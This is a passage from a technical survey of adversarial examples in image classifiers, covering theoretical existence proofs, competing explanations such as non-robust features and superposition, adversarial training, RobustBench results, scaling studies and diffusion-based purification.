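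1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

with ε = 0.1, which is 95% when n = 500. A hemisphere is also the worst case, since any other set covering half the sphere has at least as many points within ε of it. If a classifier gives some label to at most half of the sphere, nearly every point with that label is therefore close to a point with a different one.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task with a known right answer. They trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point was on, where the spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. They searched for errors with projected gradient descent, keeping each point on its own sphere so that its true label could not change.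 The nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also proved a limit that applies to every classifier. If it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives 0.10 and a rate of one in a million gives 0.21. Making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubles the distance. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and all came close to this limit.

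Similar results hold in other spaces. For strings of n bits, *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a proof that an attacker can raise a classifier's error rate from 1% to 50% by flipping on the order of √n bits.

### From spheres to images

Pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube, not a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version for the cube. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

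1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

U measures how concentrated the class is and equals 1 when its images are spread evenly over the cube. In that case, ε = 1 gives a probability of 99.97%. The formula doesn't contain the number of pixels, so the distance is the same at every resolution, as it is for random networks.

The guarantee weakens quickly as classes become more concentrated. If each value of a 32×32 colour image may take only half of its range, U is 2³⁰⁷², and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 18, two-thirds of the length of a typical image. The formula is the same for L∞ changes, and at the usual budget of 8/255 it gives a negative number even when U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues describe their L∞ bound as particularly weak, although a tighter version helps when a class occupies a small part of the cube.

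The theorem also counts any change of label as a success, even if the altered image belongs to the new class. If natural images were spread evenly over the cube, the theorem would apply to people's labels too, and a change of length 1 would be enough to change the label people give to most images. People keep their labels after such changes, so natural images must be much more concentrated than that.

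Shafahi and colleagues reach a similar view with a thought experiment in which they enlarge MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width doubles both the image's Euclidean norm and the distance needed to fool the best possible classifier, so the change needed stays the same relative to the image. Ordinarily trained networks became easier to fool as the digits grew, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weak training. They also compared 56×56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost as many pixel values, and found the photographs much easier to attack. They conclude that image complexity matters more than the number of pixels, and call the question in their title ill-posed.

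### Whether the proofs explain real attacks

Training changes the weights, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Some evidence suggests that trained networks remain vulnerable. Daniely and Schacham trained small networks to separate odd from even digits, with each image rescaled to a length of 28 so that ‖x‖/√d equals 1. Using gradient descent, they found changes at most a few units long that fooled the networks on most images. The average L2 change that Carlini and Wagner's attack made to reach a random target label was about three times as long on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. At equal brightness, ImageNet photographs are about nine times as long as CIFAR-10 ones, so the change relative to the image's length fell to about a third. The theorems' scaling would predict a ninth. The comparison is rough because the networks differed and the ImageNet network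 had 1,000 labels instead of ten.

Proofs about trained networks cover much narrower cases. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* describes a result for trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which holds when the number of training images is at most √d, where d is the number of input values per image. For 224×224 color photographs, that is about 388 images, far fewer than practical networks are trained on.

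Defenders of the random-network account can reply that training starts from random weights and that the usual loss doesn't reward robustness. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues found support for this when they started a simple network at settings that classified both spheres perfectly and continued ordinary training. The average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Random weights therefore explain why networks are vulnerable by default, but the vulnerability need not be permanent, because adversarial training produces networks that resist attack much better.

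The geometric account explains real images less well. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues constructed a set of 1% of MNIST digits that lies 6.59 away from the average digit. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, so its error rate doesn't force them to be that close. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist when each class is concentrated in a small region. Shafahi and colleagues answer that adding slight noise to the images spreads them out enough for the theorems to apply in principle, but the resulting guarantee may be too weak to matter. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that concentration of measure alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples. Concentration also doesn't explain why a single gradient step finds them so easily, which the random-network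 proofs do.

Human vision is further evidence that adversarial examples are not inevitable. Daniely and Schacham point out that an example counts as adversarial only if a person still classifies it correctly, so a classifier more robust than the network already exists. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) makes the same argument but grants that people make some errors. This evidence is limited because people may not have faced an attack as strong as those on networks. The perturbations that slightly swayed their choices were only transferred from networks. Still, those perturbations rarely changed what people called the object, while changes of the same size or smaller defeat undefended networks almost every time.

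This argument counts against proofs that cover every classifier, but not against the theorems about random networks, which hold even where a robust classifier exists. A robust classifier could also exist but be hard to find. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* proves that for some tasks, learning a robust classifier takes far more computation than learning an ordinary one.

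## Experiments on why networks respond to changes people ignore

The existence proofs don't identify what a trained network picks up in a perturbation that people ignore. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that it picks up patterns that people can't see but that predict the correct label, even in new photographs.

### Useful but fragile features

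For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst permitted change to each image:

average of [minimum over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. Suppose a classifier separates cats (+1) from dogs (−1) using two measurements, A and B, and the attacker can move either one by 0.2.

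| Measurement | Average for cats and dogs | Standard deviation within a class | Average y·f(x) | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ear shape | +1 and −1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| B, a faint texture | +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.89 | −0.89 |

B predicts the class better than A on ordinary images, so a classifier trained only for accuracy relies on it heavily. The attack reverses B but barely weakens A.

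### Training on images stripped of non-robust features

Nobody can delete such features from photographs directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until that network's last internal layer responded as it did to the first image. They gave the result the first image's label. Any feature the network did not use still came from the random image, so it no longer predicted the label.

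They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the process with a standard network as the filter.

| Training | No attack | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
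| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The network in the second row was trained without adversarial examples, yet it resisted many attacks. The control shows that the filtering process alone doesn't produce this resistance. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method. The filtered images still gave much less protection than adversarial training, especially at the larger budget.

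### Learning from "wrong" labels

The other experiment tests whether the perturbations themselves contain useful features:

1. Train a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a new label t and perturb the image, within an L2 budget of 0.5, so that the network answers t.
3. Relabel the image as t.
4. Train a new network on these images alone.
5. Test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

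The altered images look almost the same as the originals, so the training set looks mislabelled to a person. Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class t either at random or by moving every label one place along the list, so that cats became "deer". They also ran the experiment on a subset of ImageNet with nine animal classes, using an L2 budget of 3.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | ImageNet subset test accuracy |
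|---|---|---|
| Correct, unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random, perturbed images | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted by one, perturbed images | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. With random labels, the visible object has no relation to the label, so the network has to learn from the perturbations. The test images contain no perturbations, so what the network learned must also occur in ordinary photographs of class t. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the original network, what the new network learned would not have helped it classify real images.

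The shifted labels make a harder test because a network that learned from the visible objects would label every test cat a deer and score close to zero. The 43.7% accuracy means the network often followed the imperceptible pattern even though the visible object consistently indicated a different label.

This account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from these images.

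### Critics and replies

The journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) attributed to robust features at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy obtained with random labels. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. Random labels remove the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then shifts it by 0.1 towards each assigned label, which restores a weak correlation. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they designed the shifted labels to prevent this. With those labels, a cat relabelled as a dog still has a feature value of 0.9, which indicates a cat, the wrong answer under the new labels.

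Goh also found a gap in the definition of useful, non-robust features. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), he combined a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one, and the combination counts as useful and non-robust. The reply accepts this but points out that it could not produce the shifted-label result, because the attack would reverse only the useless part.

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was merely distilling, or copying, the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answered that it can't be copying weights, because the experiment works when the two networks have different designs, and that copying useful features is what they claim happens.

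Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that carry no useful feature. His attack pushes one network towards the wrong label while keeping ten others, trained separately for the same task, on the correct one:

minimise L(f, x + δ, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y) over the ten other networks

He then tested transfer on a newly trained network and repeated the shifted-label experiment. The last two columns show how often the resulting network gave a test image its correct label and how often it gave the next label.

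| Perturbation | Fools its own network | Transfers | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the network they were computed for almost every time, but a second network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing from them about the correct classes. It learned from the visible objects instead and classified cats as "deer". Adversarial examples with and without useful features therefore exist near the same images, and ordinary PGD tends to find those with useful features.

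He also showed that vulnerability can arise without fragile features in the data. The task was to tell noisy black images from noisy white ones, with pixel values from about −1 to 1 and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the cause was overfitting.

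Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing a network's bugs would not remove those that do. They add that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between useful features and transfer, since the perturbations networks learned nothing from also didn't transfer. They also say that networks trained on shifted labels follow the perturbations more than the visible objects. Nakkiran's PGD figures support this in L2 but not in L∞, where the network followed the visible objects more often.

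### Shapes hidden in the noise

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, found recognisable shapes in perturbations by averaging them. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they attacked 270 networks using ten copies of the photograph, each with different slight random noise, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations. This cancels the noise that differs between networks and leaves the parts of the perturbations that the networks share.

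Participants who saw only an averaged perturbation, with its contrast raised, picked the original object from a list of 20 classes 80.7% of the time. In untargeted attacks, the shape in the perturbation was usually a negative of the object, which lowers the contrast of the parts that identify it. Targeted attacks more often added parts of an object from another class.

Menn and colleagues then applied the averaged perturbations to the photographs at about 5/255 and tested four networks. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 13.2%. Perturbing only the area inside the object's outline reduced accuracy to 32–37%, depending on the attack, while perturbing only the background left it at 61–69%.

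This shows that the shared part of the perturbations is both recognisable and effective. The shape itself may not be what makes it effective, because the area inside the outline also contains any faint textures that networks use to identify the object. The result also doesn't show that ordinary attacks on one network work through recognisable shapes. When perturbations were built on a single model, a separate network's accuracy at identifying objects from them was about 5%, no better than chance.

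### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) starts from the fact that natural images lie near a surface, or manifold, with perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as many dimensions as pixel space. This surface can be pictured as a flat sheet of cat and dog images halfway up a box. In the paper's small experiments, the decision boundary came to lie almost flat against the sheet early in training, rather than cutting through it as one might expect. The boundary then slowly formed shallow dimples, passing just below the cats and just above the dogs.

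Shallow dimples are easier to learn than a wall with sharp turns, but they require the network's scores to change steeply off the sheet. An attacker therefore needs only a tiny step up or down from the sheet. That step looks like noise because it is perpendicular to the directions in which real images differ.

Shamir and colleagues observed these two phases in networks trained on data lying on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that the steep slope arises in a simple case. Training a two-layer ReLU network on data confined to a flat subspace leaves a large gradient perpendicular to that subspace, and the gradient is larger when the subspace has fewer dimensions.

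The model also gives an explanation of the wrong-label experiment that doesn't rely on robust or non-robust features. Suppose a cat image is at height 0 and the first network's boundary is at −1, with "cat" above the boundary and "dog" below. The attack moves the image to −2, and the experimenter relabels it "dog". A new network trained on the relabelled image must place its boundary above −2, and a shallow dimple puts it at about −1, where the first network's boundary was. The original cat image, at 0, is therefore still on the "cat" side.

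As drawn, however, this picture suggests that a new network should learn the correct classes from any perturbation that crosses the boundary. Nakkiran's perturbations crossed it, but the new network did not learn the correct classes from them. Real images can leave the surface in thousands of directions, so the explanation probably also requires the attack to move images of the same class in similar directions. The drawing doesn't show this condition because it has only one vertical direction.

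### Interference between features in superposition

A more recent account looks inside the network. Here a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and its strength is how far the activations extend along that direction. A layer with 512 values has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, of length 1, then reading feature j from the activations h gives

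vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all other features i

This sum, called interference, stays small on natural images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 100 features each overlap the target by 0.1, raising each one by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the target.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that as superposition formed, small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack, but it left open whether the result extends to real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether changing superposition affects vulnerability and vice versa. Their toy networks had to compress 100 features into 20 values and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and, with one exception, vulnerability. Adversarial training reduced both.

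Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a toy task in which they could recompute the true class after every attack. The perturbations predicted from overlaps between features closely matched those found by PGD, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way. When the layer had enough room for every class, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples.

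Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, when this layer had only two values to represent ten classes, the overlaps between classes closely predicted how a perturbation affected classes other than the original and the target (correlation 0.89). When the layer had ten values, the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Interference at the last layer therefore explains little about attacks on the less compressed network, though interference in earlier layers could matter. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

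Superposition in real networks has to be measured indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a layer's activations using a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust ImageNet networks more accurately than those of standard ones, which suggests that the robust networks have less superposition. In the last layer Gorton and Lewis examined, images perturbed with PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did.

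Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread over an autoencoder's list of features. Adversarial training increased this number by up to 100% in two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% in ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. In a full-width CIFAR-10 network, early layers lost up to half their features and the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. Unless the autoencoder measure is misleading, these results rule out the simple version of the account, in which robustness always comes from having fewer features.

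*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this account to non-robust features. Elimadi gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. The design made this result likely, because the weak features had one-thirtieth of the strong ones' amplitude, so failing to reconstruct one added about 1/900 as much to the loss. But ordinary training kept all 100 features in two of the four settings, so the attacks did make a difference.

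### What changes in robustly trained networks

The gradient of a standard network with respect to the pixels looks like noise to people, while an adversarially trained network's gradient often traces recognisable parts of the object. Ilyas and colleagues derive a version of this effect for two classes with Gaussian measurements. The best ordinary classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance. In the cats and dogs example above, ear shape gets a weight of 1 and the faint texture gets a weight of 0.1/0.0025 = 40. The gradient therefore points almost entirely along the texture, although cats and dogs differ ten times as much in ear shape.

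Robust training has the same effect as assuming that every measurement is noisier than it is, which affects precise measurements most. At one moderate setting in the formula, the weights become 0.69 for ear shape and 0.36 for texture, and the gradient points mainly along the visible difference.

Shamir and colleagues attribute the same change to deeper dimples, which put the decision boundary further from the surface. The shortest path across the boundary then runs partly along the surface, towards real images of the other class.

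McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, tested whether robust networks are also better models of human vision. They used brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs, and fitted a linear formula that used a network's internal features to predict activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Fourteen networks predicted the responses about equally well.

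They then searched for small perturbations that would change the predictions. In a pilot test, people couldn't detect changes of the size used. Those changes could push the predicted response to a face far outside its normal range, while shuffled noise of the same size had little effect. Perturbations built on one standard network often failed to affect the others. Networks trained to be robust gave steadier predictions. Perturbations built on them also affected other models and changed the images in ways people could interpret.

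McNeal and Ratan Murty infer that robust networks better capture the directions to which the brain responds, but they did not test this by scanning people as they viewed the altered images. The poor transfer between standard networks suggests that many of their sensitive directions are not shared, as with Nakkiran's perturbations. However, McNeal and Ratan Murty's attacks took only one step and targeted a brain response instead of a label.

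### Predictions that separate the accounts

Each account can explain both transfer and the wrong-label result, so these findings don't show which account is right. Gorton and Lewis, for example, suggest that networks learn the correct classes from perturbations because the perturbations are interfering combinations of useful features.

A better test would remove superposition from a network trained on ordinary photographs. The network should become much more robust if interference is the main cause of its vulnerability, but remain vulnerable if the main cause is fragile patterns in the data. But Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to control superposition in a real network. Stevinson and colleagues' toy task can't replace this test, because every input in it counts towards the true class. The task contains no patterns that predict the label but that people would ignore, so removing superposition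 left an attacker nothing to exploit.

Ilyas and colleagues kept the network the same and changed the data, using their filtered images. The large gain in robustness is good evidence that the data matter, but it doesn't rule out superposition, since filtered images may also give a network fewer features to store.

The accounts also differ over the direction of a perturbation. Under the dimpled manifold model, it should point almost entirely away from the surface of natural images, whereas a perturbation containing recognisable object parts should lie partly along that surface. Shamir and colleagues approximate the surface with an autoencoder and report that perturbations along it behave very differently from those that leave it. Menn and colleagues' averages may not contradict this, because averaging over 270 networks removes what is peculiar to each one and could reveal a small shared component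 along the surface, even if most of each perturbation points away from it. Measuring both components in the same perturbations and testing each on other networks would show which one transfers.

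## How well defences hold: benchmarks and certificates

Adversarial training has withstood adaptive attacks better than any other practical defence against pixel changes. Two alternatives are to clean an image before classifying it and to prove that no change within some limit can alter the predicted class.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training puts the fixed-budget attack inside the training problem:

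minimise over θ the average of [maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

For each batch of images, the training program first works on the inner maximum, the attacker's problem, by running a few steps of PGD to find a damaging δ. It then works on the outer minimum, the defender's problem, by computing the loss on the altered images with their original labels and adjusting the parameters to lower that loss. The next attack targets the updated network.

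The search for δ makes training take much more compute. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for the usual ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary training step. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of three to thirty times for a whole training run.

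Training with one signed step instead of PGD takes less computation but can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way at 12/255 classified 80% of unaltered images correctly but 0.00% under AutoAttack. Starting the step from a random point didn't prevent the collapse. Two newer one-step methods avoided it and kept 30% and 32% accuracy under the attack.

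### The loss of clean accuracy

Even when it works, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images. Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts this, because some of the fragile features that the network learns to ignore are useful. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* tries to recover these useful features by leaving the most important parts of each training image, as marked by a person or another network, unperturbed. The method improved clean accuracy, and it improved accuracy under attack most at small perturbation budgets. It presumably protects less well at larger budgets, since Menn and colleagues found that perturbations do most of their damage inside the object's outline.

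*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss of clean accuracy in 186 defended networks from RobustBench, the public leaderboard. The table gives the average loss in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Benchmark | Against an ordinary network of the same or a similar design | Exact design matches only | Against the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
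| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The last column overstates how much clean accuracy is lost by making a network robust, because the best ordinary networks also have better designs and, in some cases, far more training data. The first two columns may understate the loss, since about a quarter of the defended CIFAR-10 networks in the first row used extra data, which should raise clean accuracy too.

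### What RobustBench measures

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every network it lists and reports the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly. To keep this test meaningful, Croce and colleagues generally accept only defences that have usable gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop on the input. They also welcome attacks adapted to a particular defence. The leaderboard ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that AutoAttack or an adapted attack has produced.

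The table shows selected RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. MeanSparse is added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features, and MixedNUTS combines a robust network with an ordinary one. The neural ODE defence adds a block designed to pull perturbed features back towards stable points.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
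|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.2% | 70.1% | 69.7% |
| Stable neural ODE | 93.7% | 71.3% | 64.2% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MeanSparse appeared to add 1.6 points, but under an adapted attack the network did slightly worse with it than without it. The attack replaced an awkward step with a simpler one when computing the gradient, a method Athalye and colleagues had used against image-cleaning defences.

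A newer result needs similar caution. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) reports a network that scores 0.6 points above the previous record under standard AutoAttack for CIFAR-10 networks without post-processing. If that record is Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.7%, the new figure is about 74.3%. The method, which filters each image before classifying it, improved comparable networks by 6 to 9 points under standard AutoAttack, but by only 2 to 6 points under a version that uses more compute to average gradients over random noise.

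On ImageNet at 4/255, the leaderboard's top network scores 62.1% under AutoAttack and 78.8% on clean images, according to Bunzel. It also uses MeanSparse, so an adapted attack might lower its score. Wang and colleagues reported a higher figure, 71.0% with 83.9% clean accuracy, for a transformer with a billion parameters trained on more than a billion web images. To save computation, they trained mostly on shrunken images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with stronger ones. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about twenty times as much computation.

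The best robustness figures are about 74% on CIFAR-10 and 71% on ImageNet. The perturbation budget on ImageNet is half as large, so these figures can't be used to compare how hard robustness is to achieve on the two datasets. When Bunzel analysed the leaderboards in July 2026, they contained no entry newer than 2024.

### How far scaling can go

Adding parameters and data drove most of the recent progress, and Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether it could finish the job on CIFAR-10. They trained convolutional networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million artificial images. Image generators produced these sets at seven levels of quality, measured by FID. The researchers then fitted formulas to the results. One of them has the form

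L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is a loss that mixes performance on clean and attacked images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. B and E both depend on the quality of the images, and better images lower the loss.

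According to the fitted exponents, network size (N) and the number of training images (D) should grow at about the same rate. With a hundred times the compute, the best network would be about nine times as large and trained on about eleven times as many images. By this standard, an earlier record holder with 267 million parameters was too large and trained on too little data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training compute on a network with 79 million parameters and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.7% to 71.6%. A much larger run, with 300 million distinct artificial images, set the record of 73.71%.

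The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with perfect artificial images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record run. On 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024, the computation would take some 3,000 years.

Predicting results at a billion times the largest budget tested is risky, and the study covers one family of networks and one training recipe. Wang and colleagues saw no levelling off on ImageNet within the range they tried. It is safer to conclude that this recipe cannot reach 90% with any practical budget. Better training methods or network designs could change the curve.

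### When people fail the same test

A plateau below 100% could come from an error in the formula or from attacked images that no longer show what their labels say. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions, rated their confidence as high or low, and then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

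Participants got about 64% of the attacked images right on average, roughly a quarter lower than their score on the clean versions. GPT-4 got 44% right. Assuming people would have recognised all 7,371 images on which the attack failed, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. For 39% of these, most judges made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look like the wrong class. Others no longer showed any clear object.

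Three judges from the team that ran the study are a small and not very independent sample. They also misclassified some clean versions of the images, so the attack didn't cause all their errors. The close match between 90.46% and the plateau may be partly luck, since the human figure comes from attacks on one network and the plateau describes hypothetical, far stronger networks. But hundreds of doubtful images are hard to dismiss, especially as the rule let an image pass even when two judges out of four disagreed with its label.

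The human test suggests that AutoAttack at 8/255 can make the original label wrong or doubtful for about 7% of CIFAR-10 images, although this RobustBench budget was chosen to preserve labels. If so, a perfect score is neither possible nor desirable, because a network that still labelled a picture "horse" when it now looks like a deer would be wrong by human standards.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the record network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. The corrected score is probably too high, because the photographs for which AutoAttack found an invalid image may also have valid adversarial examples within the same budget.

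Attacks that change what people see are mainly a problem when evaluating robust networks. An attacker can fool an ordinary network with patterns that people ignore, but a robust network has learned to disregard many of those patterns, so a successful attack on it is more likely to alter what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv et al. in which images built on robust networks fooled people more easily. High success rates against undefended networks at 8/255 are therefore still good evidence that those networks make mistakes, but the last few points of robust accuracy become harder to interpret as defences improve.

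### Whether robust networks see as people do

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks and people now make the same mistakes, as deceptive images might suggest. They took four ImageNet networks trained at 4/255 and searched the latent codes of an image generator for pictures that two of the networks confidently assigned to different classes. They made 1,008 such pictures from eight classes, including lions and race cars. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

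On pictures made so that two networks gave opposite answers, each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. A person who disagreed with one network had to agree with the other, so the average over the four networks had to be 50% and isn't evidence that they match people poorly. The figures do show that no network was clearly closer to people than the others.

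A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The search had selected pictures that confuse robust networks, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. The result still shows that resisting small pixel changes doesn't make a network categorise images as people do, which matters for semantic attacks that search a generator in much the same way.

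### Attacks outside the training budget

Training on pixel changes gave almost no protection against rotations or colour shifts in the experiments described earlier. Protection transfers better between Lp norms, at least at large scale. Wang and colleagues trained their largest network only on L∞ changes, yet it kept 70.4% accuracy at an L2 budget of 2 and 46.7% at an L1 budget of 75. The best earlier L∞-trained networks in their comparison kept 56.2% and 33.8%. They attribute the gain to the scale of training, but clean accuracy also rose, and accuracy under any attack starts from that level.

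Adversarial training against small pixel changes can make a network less accurate in bad weather, even with no attacker. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network scored 74.4%, while three networks trained against L∞ attacks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case, and adversarial training does help when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise.

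Laidlaw and colleagues tried to defend against many attacks at once by training on perturbations that stay within a small LPIPS distance of the original image. These can be slight noise, slight warps, slight recolouring or a mixture. They tested the resulting networks on five kinds of attack unseen in training, counting an image as correct only if the network withstood all five. The networks scored more than twice as high as the best alternative tested. This is the strongest evidence that a better model of perception also makes a better defence. However, it covers only changes that LPIPS rates as small, and gives no reason to expect protection against a new background or a thirty-degree rotation.

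### Cleaning the image first

Purification tries to remove the perturbation from the image and leaves the classifier unchanged. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image to mask the small adversarial pattern, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and restore a natural-looking picture. The noise must be moderate, because too little leaves part of the pattern intact and too much may cause the model to restore a different object. The process does not depend on a particular attack, so it should in principle work against unanticipated kinds.

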